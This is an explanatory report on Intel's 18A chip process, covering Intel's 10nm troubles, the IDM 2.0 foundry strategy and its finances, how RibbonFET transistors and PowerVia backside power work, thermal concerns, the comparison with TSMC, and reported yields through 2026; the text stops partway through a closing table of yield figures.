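# Intel 18A: the chip process and the future of Intel's foundry business

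## Why Intel committed itself to 18A, 2021–2024

Intel uses its 18A manufacturing process to make its most advanced processors, including the Panther Lake chips for personal computers and the Clearwater Forest chips for servers. Each transistor has a gate that surrounds the channel on all sides, a design Intel calls RibbonFET. The wiring that powers the transistors runs along the back of the chip, an arrangement Intel calls PowerVia. Intel (2026) describes 18A as the first foundry technology to bring both into high-volume manufacturing. Intel also offers the process to other companies. Its only competitors at this level are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, and Intel is the only one of the three headquartered in the United States.

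A process node is a generation of chip-making technology. Node names once matched a length on the chip, but according to Intel (2021) they stopped doing so in 1997. The name "18A" suggests 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres, but is only a label. Factories, or fabs, build chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same design. One copy cut from the wafer is a die, and a die that shares a package with others to form one processor is a tile or chiplet. Yield is the share of dies that work. Functional yield is the share that pass basic tests, and parametric yield is the share that also meet their speed and power targets. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. Its customers work from a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules, models and files for laying out a chip. Each PDK is specific to one process, so customers cannot simply move a finished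 design from one foundry to another.

### The failure at 10nm

For decades Intel designed its own processors, made them in its own fabs and usually had the best process in the industry. From 1999 to 2011 it introduced a new node every two years. The 14nm node took three years, and 10nm, due in the second half of 2016, slipped to 2017 and then to 2018. Chief executive Brian Krzanich then delayed volume production again, to 2019, because yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*).

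The trouble lay largely in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. Intel's machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which was too coarse for the new node's finest features, so Intel had to expose the wafer up to six times to print a single feature. Each additional exposure takes time and can introduce defects. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light, avoid most of this repetition, but Intel had decided against them for 10nm. TechCentral reported that Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, later listed a decision against EUV among the mistakes that had hurt Intel's factories. Intel had also attempted a very aggressive shrink with new cobalt wiring, according to *Intel on the Brink of Death* (Patel, Doug and Xie, 2024), while TSMC had chosen a less ambitious 10nm process and delivered it on time.

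TSMC started volume production of its 7nm node, the rival to Intel's 10nm, in April 2018, the same month as Krzanich's announcement. By July 2020 it had made a billion working 7nm dies for dozens of customers. TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) explains that a company that makes more chips can correct its process sooner, because engineers learn from each batch where defects arise. TSMC says it moved to 5nm in 2020 and to 3nm in 2022. Intel's own 7nm node was also running late, according to CRN's *Intel's 9 Biggest Moves Under Pat Gelsinger In His First 3 Years*. AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, bought its wafers from TSMC and took business from Intel in data centres.

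### Five nodes in four years

Gelsinger had joined Intel in 1979 and become its first chief technology officer before he left. He returned in February 2021, and on 23 March he presented a strategy called IDM 2.0. IDM stands for "integrated device manufacturer", a company that both designs and makes its chips. Intel planned to keep making most of its products itself, to buy more wafers from outside foundries, including for its core processors, and to open its own foundry business (Intel, 2021). The new business would make chips based on Arm and RISC-V designs as well as Intel's x86, so its customers would include companies whose products competed with Intel's.

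Intel also promised two new fabs in Arizona for about $20 billion. They were to start production in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *In strategic shift, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger will spend $20B* (2021), but Fab 52, where Intel makes 18A chips, began production in late 2025.

On 26 July 2021 Gelsinger added the technical schedule, aiming to take the lead in process performance by 2025. In February 2022 Intel brought 18A forward to the second half of 2024 (Intel, 2022) and promised investors "five nodes in four years" (Intel, 2022).

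| Node | Schedule of July 2021 | Schedule of February 2022 | Planned gain in performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | products in 2021 | already in volume production | 10–15% |
| Intel 4 | second half of 2022 | second half of 2022 | about 20% |
| Intel 3 | second half of 2023 | second half of 2023 | about 18% |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | first half of 2024 | up to 15% |
| Intel 18A | early 2025 | second half of 2024 | about 10% |

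Multiplied together, the five gains come to roughly twice the performance per watt of the last 10nm version. The count of five was a little generous, because Intel 7 was a refinement of 10nm that was nearly ready when Gelsinger announced it. The later dates mark when a node was "manufacturing-ready", which could be long before Intel made much with it. Intel declared Intel 4 ready in December 2022. Sixteen months later, the node had one product on the market, the Meteor Lake laptop processor, with a compute tile of about 70 square millimetres. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024) estimated in *Is Intel Back?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Meteor Lake had needed fewer than 20,000 wafers in a year. Apple alone was taking more than 45,000 a month from TSMC's two newest nodes. Intel had shown that it could develop processes quickly again, but its engineers were getting little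 of the practice that TSMC's got from high-volume production.

### Separate accounts for the factories

Until 2024 Intel spread the cost of its factories across its product divisions, so outsiders could not see what manufacturing earned or lost. On 2 April 2024 it began reporting Intel Foundry's results separately (Intel, 2024). The product divisions would now pay Intel Foundry a market-based price for their wafers, as they would pay any other foundry. Intel said it wanted more transparency, accountability and better incentives. For example, it wanted to discourage requests to rush a batch through the factory, which disrupt other work. These requests had fallen by 95%, according to Intel's *New Segment Reporting Webinar* (2024).

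In the recast figures, Intel Foundry lost $7.0 billion in 2023 on revenue of $18.9 billion, after losing $5.2 billion the year before. The product divisions made a combined operating profit of $11.3 billion. These results depend on the prices that one part of Intel charges another, but the foundry's sales to outside customers do not. Those sales were $953 million, or 5% of the foundry's revenue, as Constellation Research's *Intel Foundry had $7 billion operating loss in 2023* noted from the regulatory filing.

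Gelsinger expected the foundry to have its worst year in 2024 and to break even in about 2027. By 2030 Intel wanted to be the world's second-largest foundry, with an operating margin of 30%. To get from a margin of minus 37% to break-even, Intel counted on better technology, meaning 18A and its successors, for 9 to 11 percentage points, only about a quarter of the improvement. It expected another 12 to 14 points from capital and cost efficiency, 7 to 9 from making more of its own products in-house and running the fabs fuller, and 5 to 7 from operating expenses that grew more slowly than sales.

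### Why Intel needs outside customers

A fab costs almost as much half empty as full, and each generation costs more. Intel estimated that a factory for 10,000 wafers a week cost about $12.5 billion before EUV and about $25 billion with it; High-NA EUV, the next type of lithography machine, would raise the figure to between $25 billion and $30 billion. Such a factory can process 520,000 wafers a year. Spread over eight years, the period over which Intel writes off its equipment, $25 billion comes to about $6,000 for every wafer, before materials, wages or power. If the factory runs half full, the figure is $12,000. (The division treats buildings and machines alike, which real accounts do not.)

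TSMC carries this burden more easily because it has old fabs, as Patel and colleagues explained in April 2024. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, but the machines last far longer, and more than 90% of all chip-making tools shipped since 1990 are still in use. After a fab's fifth year, its largest cost nearly disappears, but customers keep buying its wafers for cars, appliances and network equipment. The cash from these older nodes pays for new fabs, which consume more money than they earn for several years.

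Intel had no such reserve. Its factories made chips only for Intel, whose processors always needed the newest node, so it stripped and refitted each line after a few generations. Outside customers could keep the older lines busy once Intel's own products had moved on. They could also replace some of the volume Intel had missed in mobile phones, where it had turned down the contract for the iPhone's processor. Most of the growth in leading-edge wafers went on to come from phones, and Intel's competitors gained that growth and much of the learning that came with it.

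Patel and colleagues judged that Intel needed capacity for at least 150,000 leading-edge wafers a month to stay competitive with TSMC. That is about 34,600 wafers a week, or 3.46 factories of the size in Intel's estimate. Those factories would cost $87 billion at $25 billion each, or $104 billion at $30 billion each. A build-out for 18A alone would fall near the lower figure, because Intel planned to introduce High-NA machines with 14A, the node after 18A. The EUV lines that Intel already owned would reduce the cost somewhat. These totals scale with the threshold of 150,000 wafers, which is SemiAnalysis's own judgement.

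Intel could not come close to paying for this from its earnings. It had roughly broken even in 2023, and its free cash flow had been negative for two years. Patel and colleagues estimated that Intel might raise about $120 billion from lenders, governments and financial partners, but doubted that even this would be enough. Intel's capital spending from 2021 to 2025 came to well over $100 billion, according to *Intel’s Leading-Edge Buildout* by Moor Insights & Strategy, which has long had Intel as a client. That total covers the whole company, including projects that Intel later slowed or cancelled.

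### The end of 20A

Intel originally planned to introduce RibbonFET and PowerVia in a commercial product on an earlier node, 20A, and then refine them in 18A. That product was the Arrow Lake processor. In 2023 Intel showed a wafer of Arrow Lake chips made on 20A. On 4 September 2024 it dropped 20A from production, and TSMC made the Arrow Lake compute tiles instead.

Ben Sell, a vice president in Intel's Technology Development group, gave Intel's explanation in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (Sell, 2024). He wrote that early success with 18A allowed Intel to move engineers off 20A sooner than planned. Intel had expected to need the lessons of 20A production to raise 18A's yields, but 18A's defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer, was already below 0.40. If defects fall at random, a density of 0.40 leaves about 67% of one-square-centimetre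 dies without a defect, and about 82% of dies half that size. Sell concluded that "the economics are right for us to make the transition now".

heise online's *Intel skips 20A production* took a more sceptical view and described the announcement as a cancellation packaged as good news. The two readings are compatible. A company short of cash had every reason not to equip a production line for a node with one product and a short life, even if 18A was doing as well as Sell wrote. The decision still had costs. Five months earlier, Nellis and Cherney (2024), in *Intel discloses US$7 billion operating loss for chip-making unit*, had reported Gelsinger's aim of cutting the share of wafers that Intel bought from outside from about 30% to 20%, and Arrow Lake now pulled the other way. And 18A would have to bring both new technologies into volume production at once, with no commercial node before it.

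### Gelsinger's removal

On 2 December 2024, Intel (2024) announced that Gelsinger had retired the day before. According to Fortune (2024), several outlets reported that an impatient board had forced him out. Gelsinger later said that he had wanted to finish what he started but "was not given the opportunity", as translated in Windows Central's *Intel’s former CEO speaks out*. Patel and colleagues wrote, without giving a source, that he and the board split over a plan he presented at his last board meeting to keep spending heavily on the foundry.

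Their article, published a week after the announcement, furiously attacked the board. They argued that Intel's processors had sold for decades because of better manufacturing and software that ran only on x86, and that Intel was losing both advantages. Apple, Amazon and others had moved to Arm designs. Intel's chips used about twice the silicon area of the best competing ones, and Lunar Lake, a processor that Intel outsourced to TSMC, earned a gross margin in the teens. By contrast, they saw the foundry as the only realistic American alternative to TSMC if China moved against Taiwan. They thought 18A would probably be the best process outside TSMC if it reached volume production.

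Patel and colleagues estimated that saving the foundry would take $36.5 billion for wafer-making equipment alone over the next three years, even with a much reduced building programme, and at least another $15–20 billion for buildings and other expenses. They wanted Intel to sell its PC processor business and other units to buyers who would sign long-term manufacturing agreements. As a precedent, they cited AMD's sale of its fabs in 2009. The new owner, GlobalFoundries, also had long-term supply agreements with AMD, but it lost $22.4 billion over the following decade and gave up on leading-edge processes at 7nm. Patel and colleagues concluded that a separate foundry would need about $50 billion in fresh capital, though the same history could equally be a reason not to separate it at all.

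The board ranked Intel's priorities differently. "We must put our product group at the center of all we do," its chair, Frank Yeary, said in Intel's announcement, because customers demanded it. He promised a simpler, leaner company that would restore investors' confidence. Yeary still called a return to process leadership "central to product leadership", and Intel left the foundry's management in place. There was a stronger argument for putting products first in Intel's accounts than in the announcement. The product divisions earned the company's profits and placed about 95% of the foundry's orders. With so few other customers, the foundry could hardly survive a collapse in sales of Intel's own processors.

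These judgements date from December 2024, before anyone had sold a chip made on 18A. Intel's former leaders were just as divided. In October 2024, four former directors had publicly urged Intel to split into a design company and a foundry (Brice, 2024). Craig Barrett, a former chief executive, called a split "the dumbest idea around" in Fortune (2025) and suggested firing the board and rehiring Gelsinger. The board instead appointed Lip-Bu Tan, a chip industry veteran and former Intel director, who took over in March 2025. In *Introducing Intel's Next CEO*, Yeary told employees that under Tan the company would be both "a world-class products company" and "a world-class foundry".

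## How the 18A transistor and its backside power supply work

The two new technologies in 18A complement each other. RibbonFET, the new transistor, helps most when a chip runs at low voltage, for example in a laptop on battery. PowerVia, the new power supply, helps most at high voltage, when a processor core runs at full speed.

### From fins to ribbons

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin layer of insulation separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current flow. The voltage at which this happens is the threshold voltage.

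Below the threshold voltage, the current through a transistor falls steeply but never reaches zero, and a processor has billions of transistors leaking at once. Shrinking the transistor makes this worse because a shorter channel puts the drain closer to the source, and the drain's electric field weakens the gate's control of the channel. Current then leaks through the parts of the channel furthest from the gate.

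Until 2011 Intel's gates lay flat on top of the channel. Intel then turned the channel into an upright fin and wrapped the gate around three of its sides, as Club386's *Intel Panther Lake’s architecture prowess promises a shake-up of the laptop market* explains. This design, the FinFET, served Intel from its 22nm node to Intel 3. Its weak spot is at the bottom of the fin, where the gate cannot reach around the silicon (RCR Wireless' *Research note*). RibbonFET replaces the fin with flat ribbons stacked one above another, and the gate surrounds each ribbon on all four sides. Intel stacks four ribbons, where TSMC and Samsung use three, according to Futurum's *Will Intel 18A-P Risk Production Bring External Foundry Customers Through the Door?*

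A gate with better control allows a lower threshold voltage without more leakage. Leakage falls tenfold each time the threshold rises by a certain step, and better control shrinks that step, down to a physical limit of about 60 millivolts (mV) at room temperature. If a FinFET has a 70 mV step and a 300 mV threshold, for example, a ribbon transistor with a 63 mV step could have a 270 mV threshold without leaking more.

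Those 30 mV matter more at low voltage than at high voltage. In the simplest model, a transistor's current grows with the square of the overdrive, which is the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. With a 0.5 V supply, the lower threshold raises the overdrive from 200 to 230 mV and the current by 32%. With a 1.1 V supply, it raises the overdrive from 800 to 830 mV and the current by only 8%. A designer can use the extra current for speed, or keep the old speed and lower the voltage to save power.

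Ribbons also give designers a finer choice of transistor strength. To strengthen a FinFET, a designer has to add a whole fin, but with a ribbon they can just make it wider. A wider ribbon carries more current and switches the next transistor sooner, but it also has a larger gate to charge, so each switch takes more energy. Designers can therefore use wide ribbons on the few paths that limit a chip's clock speed and narrow ones elsewhere. 18A offers two widths in its high-performance cells, which are 180 nanometres tall, and three in its denser 160-nanometre cells. Designers can also choose among four pairs of threshold voltages, which Intel sets by adjusting the materials around the channel without changing the transistor's dimensions.

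### Power from the back

In a conventional chip, all the wiring lies above the transistors, in 15 or more layers that become finer towards the bottom. Power enters through the thick wires at the top and passes down through the thin ones. The power wires take up space that signal wires need, and the resistance of every layer lowers the voltage. When many transistors switch at once, the sudden demand for current makes the voltage briefly fall further, which is called voltage droop.

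Transistors slow down when their voltage falls, so designers set the supply higher than the chip usually needs, which constantly wastes power. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, an Intel white paper (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), puts the waste due to this voltage droop at 174 watts in a 1,000-watt AI processor and 1,528 watts in a 5,000-watt one. Those figures cover the whole supply path from the circuit board inwards, but PowerVia improves only the part on the die.

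To make a chip with PowerVia, Intel first builds the transistors and then the signal wiring above them. It turns the wafer over and bonds the finished front to a second wafer, called the carrier, for support. Then it thins the original wafer from the back until very little silicon remains. Tiny vertical connections, called nano-scale through-silicon vias, carry power through this remaining layer to the transistors' contacts. Every standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that designers use to build chips, has its own. Finally, Intel adds thick power wires to the exposed back, which will face the package. 18A also has dense capacitors close to the transistors. These store charge and release it when demand for power jumps.

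The extra steps cost money, but the front becomes cheaper to make. With the power lines gone, the lowest signal wires can be spaced further apart. The finest wires on 18A repeat every 32 nanometres, against 30 on Intel 3, and Intel can print them with a single EUV exposure. Intel says that, at two of the lowest signal layers, this removes up to 44% of the masks (the templates for the circuit pattern) and up to 42% of the process steps. It claims only that the saving helps to offset the cost of the wiring on the back.

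### What Intel measured

Intel first tried PowerVia without RibbonFET, on a 2023 test chip called Blue Sky Creek. The chip used FinFETs from the Intel 4 node and the type of small, efficient processor cores found in Meteor Lake. Because the transistors were familiar, Intel's engineers could attribute changes to the new power supply. They reported clock speeds about 6% higher, over 30% less voltage droop across the platform, and standard cells filling more than 90% of the area in large parts of the core.

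Intel then presented results for the complete process in June 2025 at the VLSI Symposium, an annual conference on chip technology. Its engineers laid out the same block of an Arm processor core on 18A and on Intel 3. At 1.1 V, the 18A version ran 25% faster or, at the same speed, used 36% less power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). At 0.75 V, it ran 18% faster or used 38% less power.

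This explains most of the confusion over how much better 18A is than Intel 3. Intel's technology brief of June 2026 leads with the 0.75 V results, while much of the press coverage in 2025 led with the 1.1 V results. Intel has also claimed 15% more performance per watt, a figure that Futurum's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape CPU Design for Diamond Rapids* (2026) lists without a voltage or test circuit. The density claims differ too. The Arm block took up 28% less area, which means 39% more circuitry in the same space, but Intel claims only a 30% increase in chip density. Memory probably accounts for part of the gap, because Intel's memory cells shrank by only an eighth.

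The papers of June 2026 separated the effects of the power supply from those of the whole process. *VLSI 2026* (2026), an article by Intel in Semiconductor Engineering, reports a peak voltage droop of under 10 mV on 18A and over 90 mV on Intel 3. On a 0.75 V supply, 90 mV would be 12% and 10 mV just over 1%. According to Intel, this improvement raises clock speeds by 5–6% over comparable wiring on the front, close to the result from Blue Sky Creek.

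Alternatively, a designer can use the improvement to reduce dynamic power, the power that switching uses. Intel put the saving at "up to 15%" in the article and "greater than 15%" in its press release (Intel (2026)). Either figure is plausible. A chip that needs 80 mV less margin on a 1 V supply can run at 0.92 V, and because dynamic power varies with the square of the voltage, it falls by about 15%. Routed blocks, in which designers had placed and connected all the cells, were about 11% smaller, at the top of a 6–11% range that depends on how much space the power lines would have taken on the front.

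| What Intel compared | Supply voltage | Gain in speed | Or saving in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm block, 18A against Intel 3 | 0.75 V | 18% | 38% |
| Arm block, 18A against Intel 3 | 1.1 V | 25% | 36% |
| Processor cores, 18A against FinFET | about 0.5 V | about 30% | – |
| Backside against frontside power | not stated | 5–6% | about 15% |

The 30% gain near 0.5 V has the broadest evidence. Intel measured about 60,000 Panther Lake dies from thousands of production wafers and compared them with FinFET cores of the same class at the same voltage, according to Futurum, a firm that also advises companies it writes about. At such low voltages, nearly all the delay comes from the transistors, so speeding them up speeds up the core by almost the same proportion. At high voltage, the transistors switch quickly and the wires account for more of the delay; Futurum described the gain there only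 as "double digits".

The Arm block showed the opposite pattern, with a larger gain at 1.1 V than at 0.75 V. As voltage rises, RibbonFET's advantage shrinks and PowerVia's grows, so the total gain can rise or fall. The two tests also used different circuits. A customer therefore cannot predict the gain for its own chip from any one of these figures. Maximum clock speed is especially uncertain because Intel 3 supports 1.3 V and 18A appears to stop at 1.1 V, as Tom's Hardware noted.

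All these measurements are Intel's own. TechInsights, an independent company that takes chips apart, found four stacked silicon nanosheets (another name for ribbons) in a Panther Lake compute die with backside power (TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026)). Intel therefore sells the transistor it described, but this does not confirm the gains in speed and power.

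### The problem of heat

The main technical objection to PowerVia is that it makes a chip harder to cool. An anonymous commenter called IanD argued this in detail in *Intel’s 18A rumors meet a thermal brick wall says SemiWiki*, below a post by Nenni on the forum of SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers. IanD claimed to have compared the two designs in thermal analyses of real high-performance chips.

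In a conventional chip, the transistors sit on about 0.7 millimetres of silicon, which conducts heat well. More than 90% of the heat leaves through this silicon to the cooler, and some of it spreads sideways, which evens out hotspots. PowerVia removes almost all of that silicon. The chip also sits the other way up in its package, so the heat must pass through the fine signal wiring and the bonding layer to reach the carrier wafer and the cooler. When another commenter objected that copper conducts heat better than silicon, IanD replied that copper fills only a small part of these layers and that the insulation around it conducts heat about a hundred times worse.

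IanD estimated that the hottest circuits in a conventional chip run about 20°C hotter than the die's surface, and that backside power can easily add another 20°C. The estimate is for fast, densely packed circuits, and many chips would heat up less. Hot transistors leak more current and wear out sooner, so a manufacturer has to improve the cooling or slow the chip down. Backside power works fairly well in laptops because they have heat pipes and fans and usually run at full power only in bursts. Phones have little room for heat pipes or fans. They also gain less from PowerVia, since low-power chips have fewer power lines to move to the back of the chip.

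TSMC's choices support this argument. TSMC says A16, its first process with backside power, is optimised for high-performance computing, and offers other advanced processes without the feature. Intel has put backside power in every version of 18A and plans to use it in 14A. That suits Intel's own processors but gives phone-chip designers no conventional alternative at the same node.

Intel addresses the heat problem with 18A-P, an improved version of the process. It lowers the whole stack's thermal resistance, or how strongly the layers impede heat, by 20–40% compared with 18A. Part of the gain comes from a bonding layer that conducts heat about 50% better. Intel also uses design software that adds structures to draw heat away and, according to PC Gamer's *Intel's 18A-P chipmaking process has started risk production* (2026), thinner carrier wafers. The temperature rise at a power density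 of 1,500 watts per square centimetre falls by up to 40%, according to Intel's data.

In IanD's example, these improvements would reduce a hotspot's temperature rise from 40°C to between 24°C and 32°C, compared with 20°C in a conventional chip. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a hotspot improves as much as the whole stack. It suggests that 18A-P removes a large part of the extra temperature rise, but not all of it. Intel's percentages compare 18A-P with 18A, so they don't show whether 18A-P is cool enough for a phone.

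### 18A-P and 18A-PT

In a routed Arm block at 0.75 V, 18A-P delivered 9% more performance than 18A at the same power, or used 18% less power at the same performance. Density is unchanged. The design rules are also the same, so customers can reuse 18A layouts and circuit libraries. Intel announced in June 2026 that 18A-P had entered risk production, the small-scale production that tests a process before volume manufacturing.

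Its most distinctive addition is a transistor option called Power Boost. In 18A, power arrives from the back but enters the transistor through a contact on the front. Power Boost adds a second contact directly on the back, which gives current another path and lowers resistance. Together with strained silicon, in which charge moves more easily, this raises frequency by over 10% at the same capacitance. Designers can use Power Boost on the circuit paths that limit clock speed and lower-energy options elsewhere.

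The other changes are smaller. Intel has added new low-power transistors and a fifth pair of threshold voltages. Resistance in the most critical connections between wiring layers falls by 10–30%. Intel has also narrowed the assumed spread between its slowest and fastest transistors by 33%. Designers have to make a chip work across that whole spread, so narrowing it lets them leave less margin.

18A-PT is for the bottom die in a stack. It adds vertical connections that run through the die, and it supports hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies without solder. A designer could place a processor on top of a base die that holds memory, so that data travels a very short distance between them. Intel expects about nine times as much bandwidth between dies per unit of area as with Intel 3-T, its earlier process for base dies, along with 20–25% higher density and 25–35% lower power.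 These estimates come from an internal analysis of April 2025 and are supported by much less evidence than the measurements for 18A and 18A-P.

### Intel and TSMC

TSMC's N2, the closest rival to 18A, also has gate-all-around transistors, but its power wiring is on the front. N2 is clearly ahead in the density of SRAM, the fast memory that takes up much of a modern processor. Tom's Hardware reported about 38 megabits per square millimetre for N2 and 31.8 for 18A, which put 18A level with TSMC's older N5 and N3E. A chip with large caches would therefore need more silicon on 18A. Logic density is harder to compare because it depends on which cells a designer chooses and how tightly they can be packed given the wiring.

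Intel is ahead of TSMC in backside power. TSMC had planned the feature for N2P, a successor to N2, but moved it to A16, which it announced in 2024 for late 2026 (AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*). TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects directly to each transistor's source and drain. This is more advanced than the original PowerVia, though Power Boost closes part of the gap. TSMC expects A16 to run 8–10% faster than N2P at the same voltage, or to use 15–20% less power at the same speed, with up to 10% more density, according to a statement in Wccftech. Those gains are roughly the size of those Intel reports for PowerVia, which makes Intel's figures easier to believe.

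Reports conflict on when TSMC's A16 will arrive. In April 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) relayed a report that volume production had slipped to 2027. In August, 황's *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC had finished developing A16 and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, Sean's *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (2026) still described A16 as a 2026 target with no revenue yet. Wccftech expects the first products in 2027 or 2028. Even on the earlier schedule, Intel started volume production with backside power about a year before TSMC.

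That lead has not slowed N2. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the node accounted for 8% of its wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's (2026) account of the results call, *台积电法说会*. TSMC expects to more than double the annual capacity of the N2 family in 2027. Its next major node, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, and A12, a version with backside power, is to follow in 2029.

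## Production and yields, 2025–2026

Intel develops its processes in Hillsboro, Oregon, and then moves them to larger factories elsewhere. The main factory for 18A is Fab 52, on the company's Ocotillo campus in Chandler, Arizona. The move is challenging because new machines have to reproduce the results that engineers achieved by tuning the original line.

### From Oregon to Arizona

In April 2025 Intel announced that 18A had entered risk production. Fab 52 followed that autumn. As of October 2025, Intel planned to start high-volume production of Panther Lake in Chandler by the end of the year and to launch Clearwater Forest in the first half of 2026, according to the Arizona Technology Council. In January 2026, Lip-Bu Tan and Dave Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, reported in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that Intel was shipping products made from 18A wafers and producing the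 wafers in both Oregon and Arizona.

| Milestone | Intel's promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18A ready for manufacturing | second half of 2024 | risk production announced in April 2025 |
| First production in the new Arizona fabs | 2024 | late 2025 |
| First Panther Lake model | by the end of 2025 | three models by the end of 2025 |
| Clearwater Forest | 2025, changed in January 2025 to the first half of 2026 | introduced in March 2026 |

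Intel missed the dates in Gelsinger's original plan but met the later ones. The later targets were also easier to meet, because a company can ship its first three models with very few wafers. Most buyers could not get a Panther Lake laptop until after the formal launch in January 2026.

A slow start does less harm if a process is used for many years. Tan said in October 2025 that the 18A family would serve at least the next three generations of Intel's PC and server products. Intel expected to make 18A chips in high volume well into the next decade, according to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025).

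### Panther Lake and Clearwater Forest

Panther Lake is a laptop processor that Intel sells as the Core Ultra Series 3. Only its compute tile, which holds the processor cores, the memory controller and a unit for AI calculations, is made on 18A. TSMC makes the larger of two graphics tiles on a 3nm process, and Intel makes the smaller one on Intel 3. TSMC also uses an older 6nm process to make the tile that handles connections such as USB and Wi-Fi.

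Only part of Panther Lake is made on 18A, which matters when Intel cites the chip as proof of the process's quality. In January, Zinsner listed battery life of up to 27 hours and a 70% improvement in graphics among the results of early reviews. The 18A compute tile contributes to the battery life, but TSMC makes the tile that provides the best graphics.

Intel had more than 200 laptop designs planned for Panther Lake at launch. By July 2026, Intel's Series 3 processors were in over 400 consumer and commercial designs, including those using Wildcat Lake, a cheaper 18A processor for mainstream laptops. Intel brought Wildcat Lake to market with the first version of its silicon. Chip designs often need at least one revision to fix errors, and each can delay a chip by months.

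Clearwater Forest, sold as the Xeon 6+, is a server processor with up to 288 small, efficient cores. Intel divides them among twelve 18A compute tiles, each with 24 cores. The compute tiles sit on three base tiles made on an Intel 3 process. Intel joins the two layers by hybrid bonding, which it calls Foveros Direct 3D. Two other tiles, made on Intel 7, handle input and output.

Intel planned to launch Clearwater Forest in 2025, but in January of that year it postponed the launch and blamed the packaging, not 18A. The explanation is plausible because the processor combines many tiles, and a single failed bond can ruin it. If each of twelve bonds succeeded 99% of the time, only 89% of the assembled processors would work, and at 98% only 78% would. Each failure could also waste tiles that had passed testing. Panther Lake, which used the same process in a simpler package, stayed on schedule.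 However, the delay also gave Intel more time to improve 18A's yields before it had to supply a large server chip.

Intel introduced Clearwater Forest in March 2026, though Zinsner later counted the launch as a second-quarter event. Both dates fall within the revised schedule.

### The yield figures

In August 2025 Reuters reported that only about 5% of the Panther Lake dies Intel printed in late 2024 had met its specifications, and that the share had risen to about 10% by that summer. The figures came from unnamed people who knew Intel's test data. One of them cautioned that Intel could claim a higher number if it counted dies that missed some performance targets, so the figures were much closer to parametric yield than to functional yield. Reuters also reported that Intel usually wanted a yield above 50% before it increased production, and made most of its profit once yields reached 70–80%.

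Zinsner told Reuters that the yields were better than that, but gave no number. Intel said that Panther Lake was fully on track. A month before the Reuters report, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc had put 18A's yield at 55%. The two estimates differ by 45 percentage points, which is too much for ordinary error, so either the sources counted different things or at least one of them was badly informed.

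Intel was more open about the effect on its profits. In October 2025 it told investors that yields were good enough to supply its products but too low to earn normal margins, and that fixing this would take all of 2026. Brandsit's *Intel beats forecasts thanks to cost cuts, but struggles with 18A production* reported that management did not expect 18A yields to reach an acceptable level until 2027. Zinsner defined that level as what the industry would consider acceptable and did not give a percentage.

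A month later John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, said that 18A's yields were improving by about 7% a month. How fast that is depends on what the 7% refers to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yield starts at 25%:

- If it gains 7 percentage points a month, it rises to 32%, then 39%, and reaches 85% in about 9 months.
- If it gains 7% of its current value, it rises to 26.75%, then 28.6%, and takes about 18 months to reach 85%.
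- If defect density falls by 7% a month and random defects cause all the losses, the same improvement takes about 30 months.

The slower readings fit better with Zinsner's forecast for 2027. No process can gain 7 percentage points a month for long, since engineers usually start by fixing the problems that are easiest to find.

Tan said in January 2026 that yields were in line with Intel's plans but below where he wanted them. He was also disappointed that Intel could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any additional working dies were likely to sell. By April, according to Tan and Zinsner (2026), yields were ahead of Intel's projections, and they were still ahead in July. Intel did not publish the projections, so outsiders could tell that yields were improving but not how high they were.

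At a Bank of America conference in June 2026, Zinsner conceded that 18A's delays came partly from taking too large a step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Intel had responded by first stabilising the chips' performance and then raising yields month by month. His admission casts doubt on the decision to drop 20A, which would have given Intel a chance to solve 18A's early problems on a smaller scale.

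In July, the research firm BlueFin Research Partners reported that Intel had overcome 18A's earlier yield problems (TechNews, *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產*, 2026). One of those problems was variation between wafers, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026). Wafers that pass through the same steps can have very different yields if, for example, one machine deposits a slightly thicker layer than another. An average yield of 60% could then include some wafers at 80% and others at 40%. This makes supply hard to plan, because Intel learns how many working chips it has only after months of processing. Shilov's article still included a warning that Intel was "not out of the woods".

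Later that month, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a Wccftech report that KeyBanc now put the yield much higher, at 85%. Wccftech had taken the figure from research notes that two social media users supplied.

In November, Tan himself put yields at 70%, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). He added that yields had been quite terrible when he became chief executive. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认* (2026) noted that he did not specify whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of dies Intel could sell.

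| Date of the figure | Who gave it | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Sell, for Intel | below 0.40 defects per cm² | chip-killing defects |
| Late 2024 | Reuters' unnamed sources | about 5% | Panther Lake dies that met specifications |
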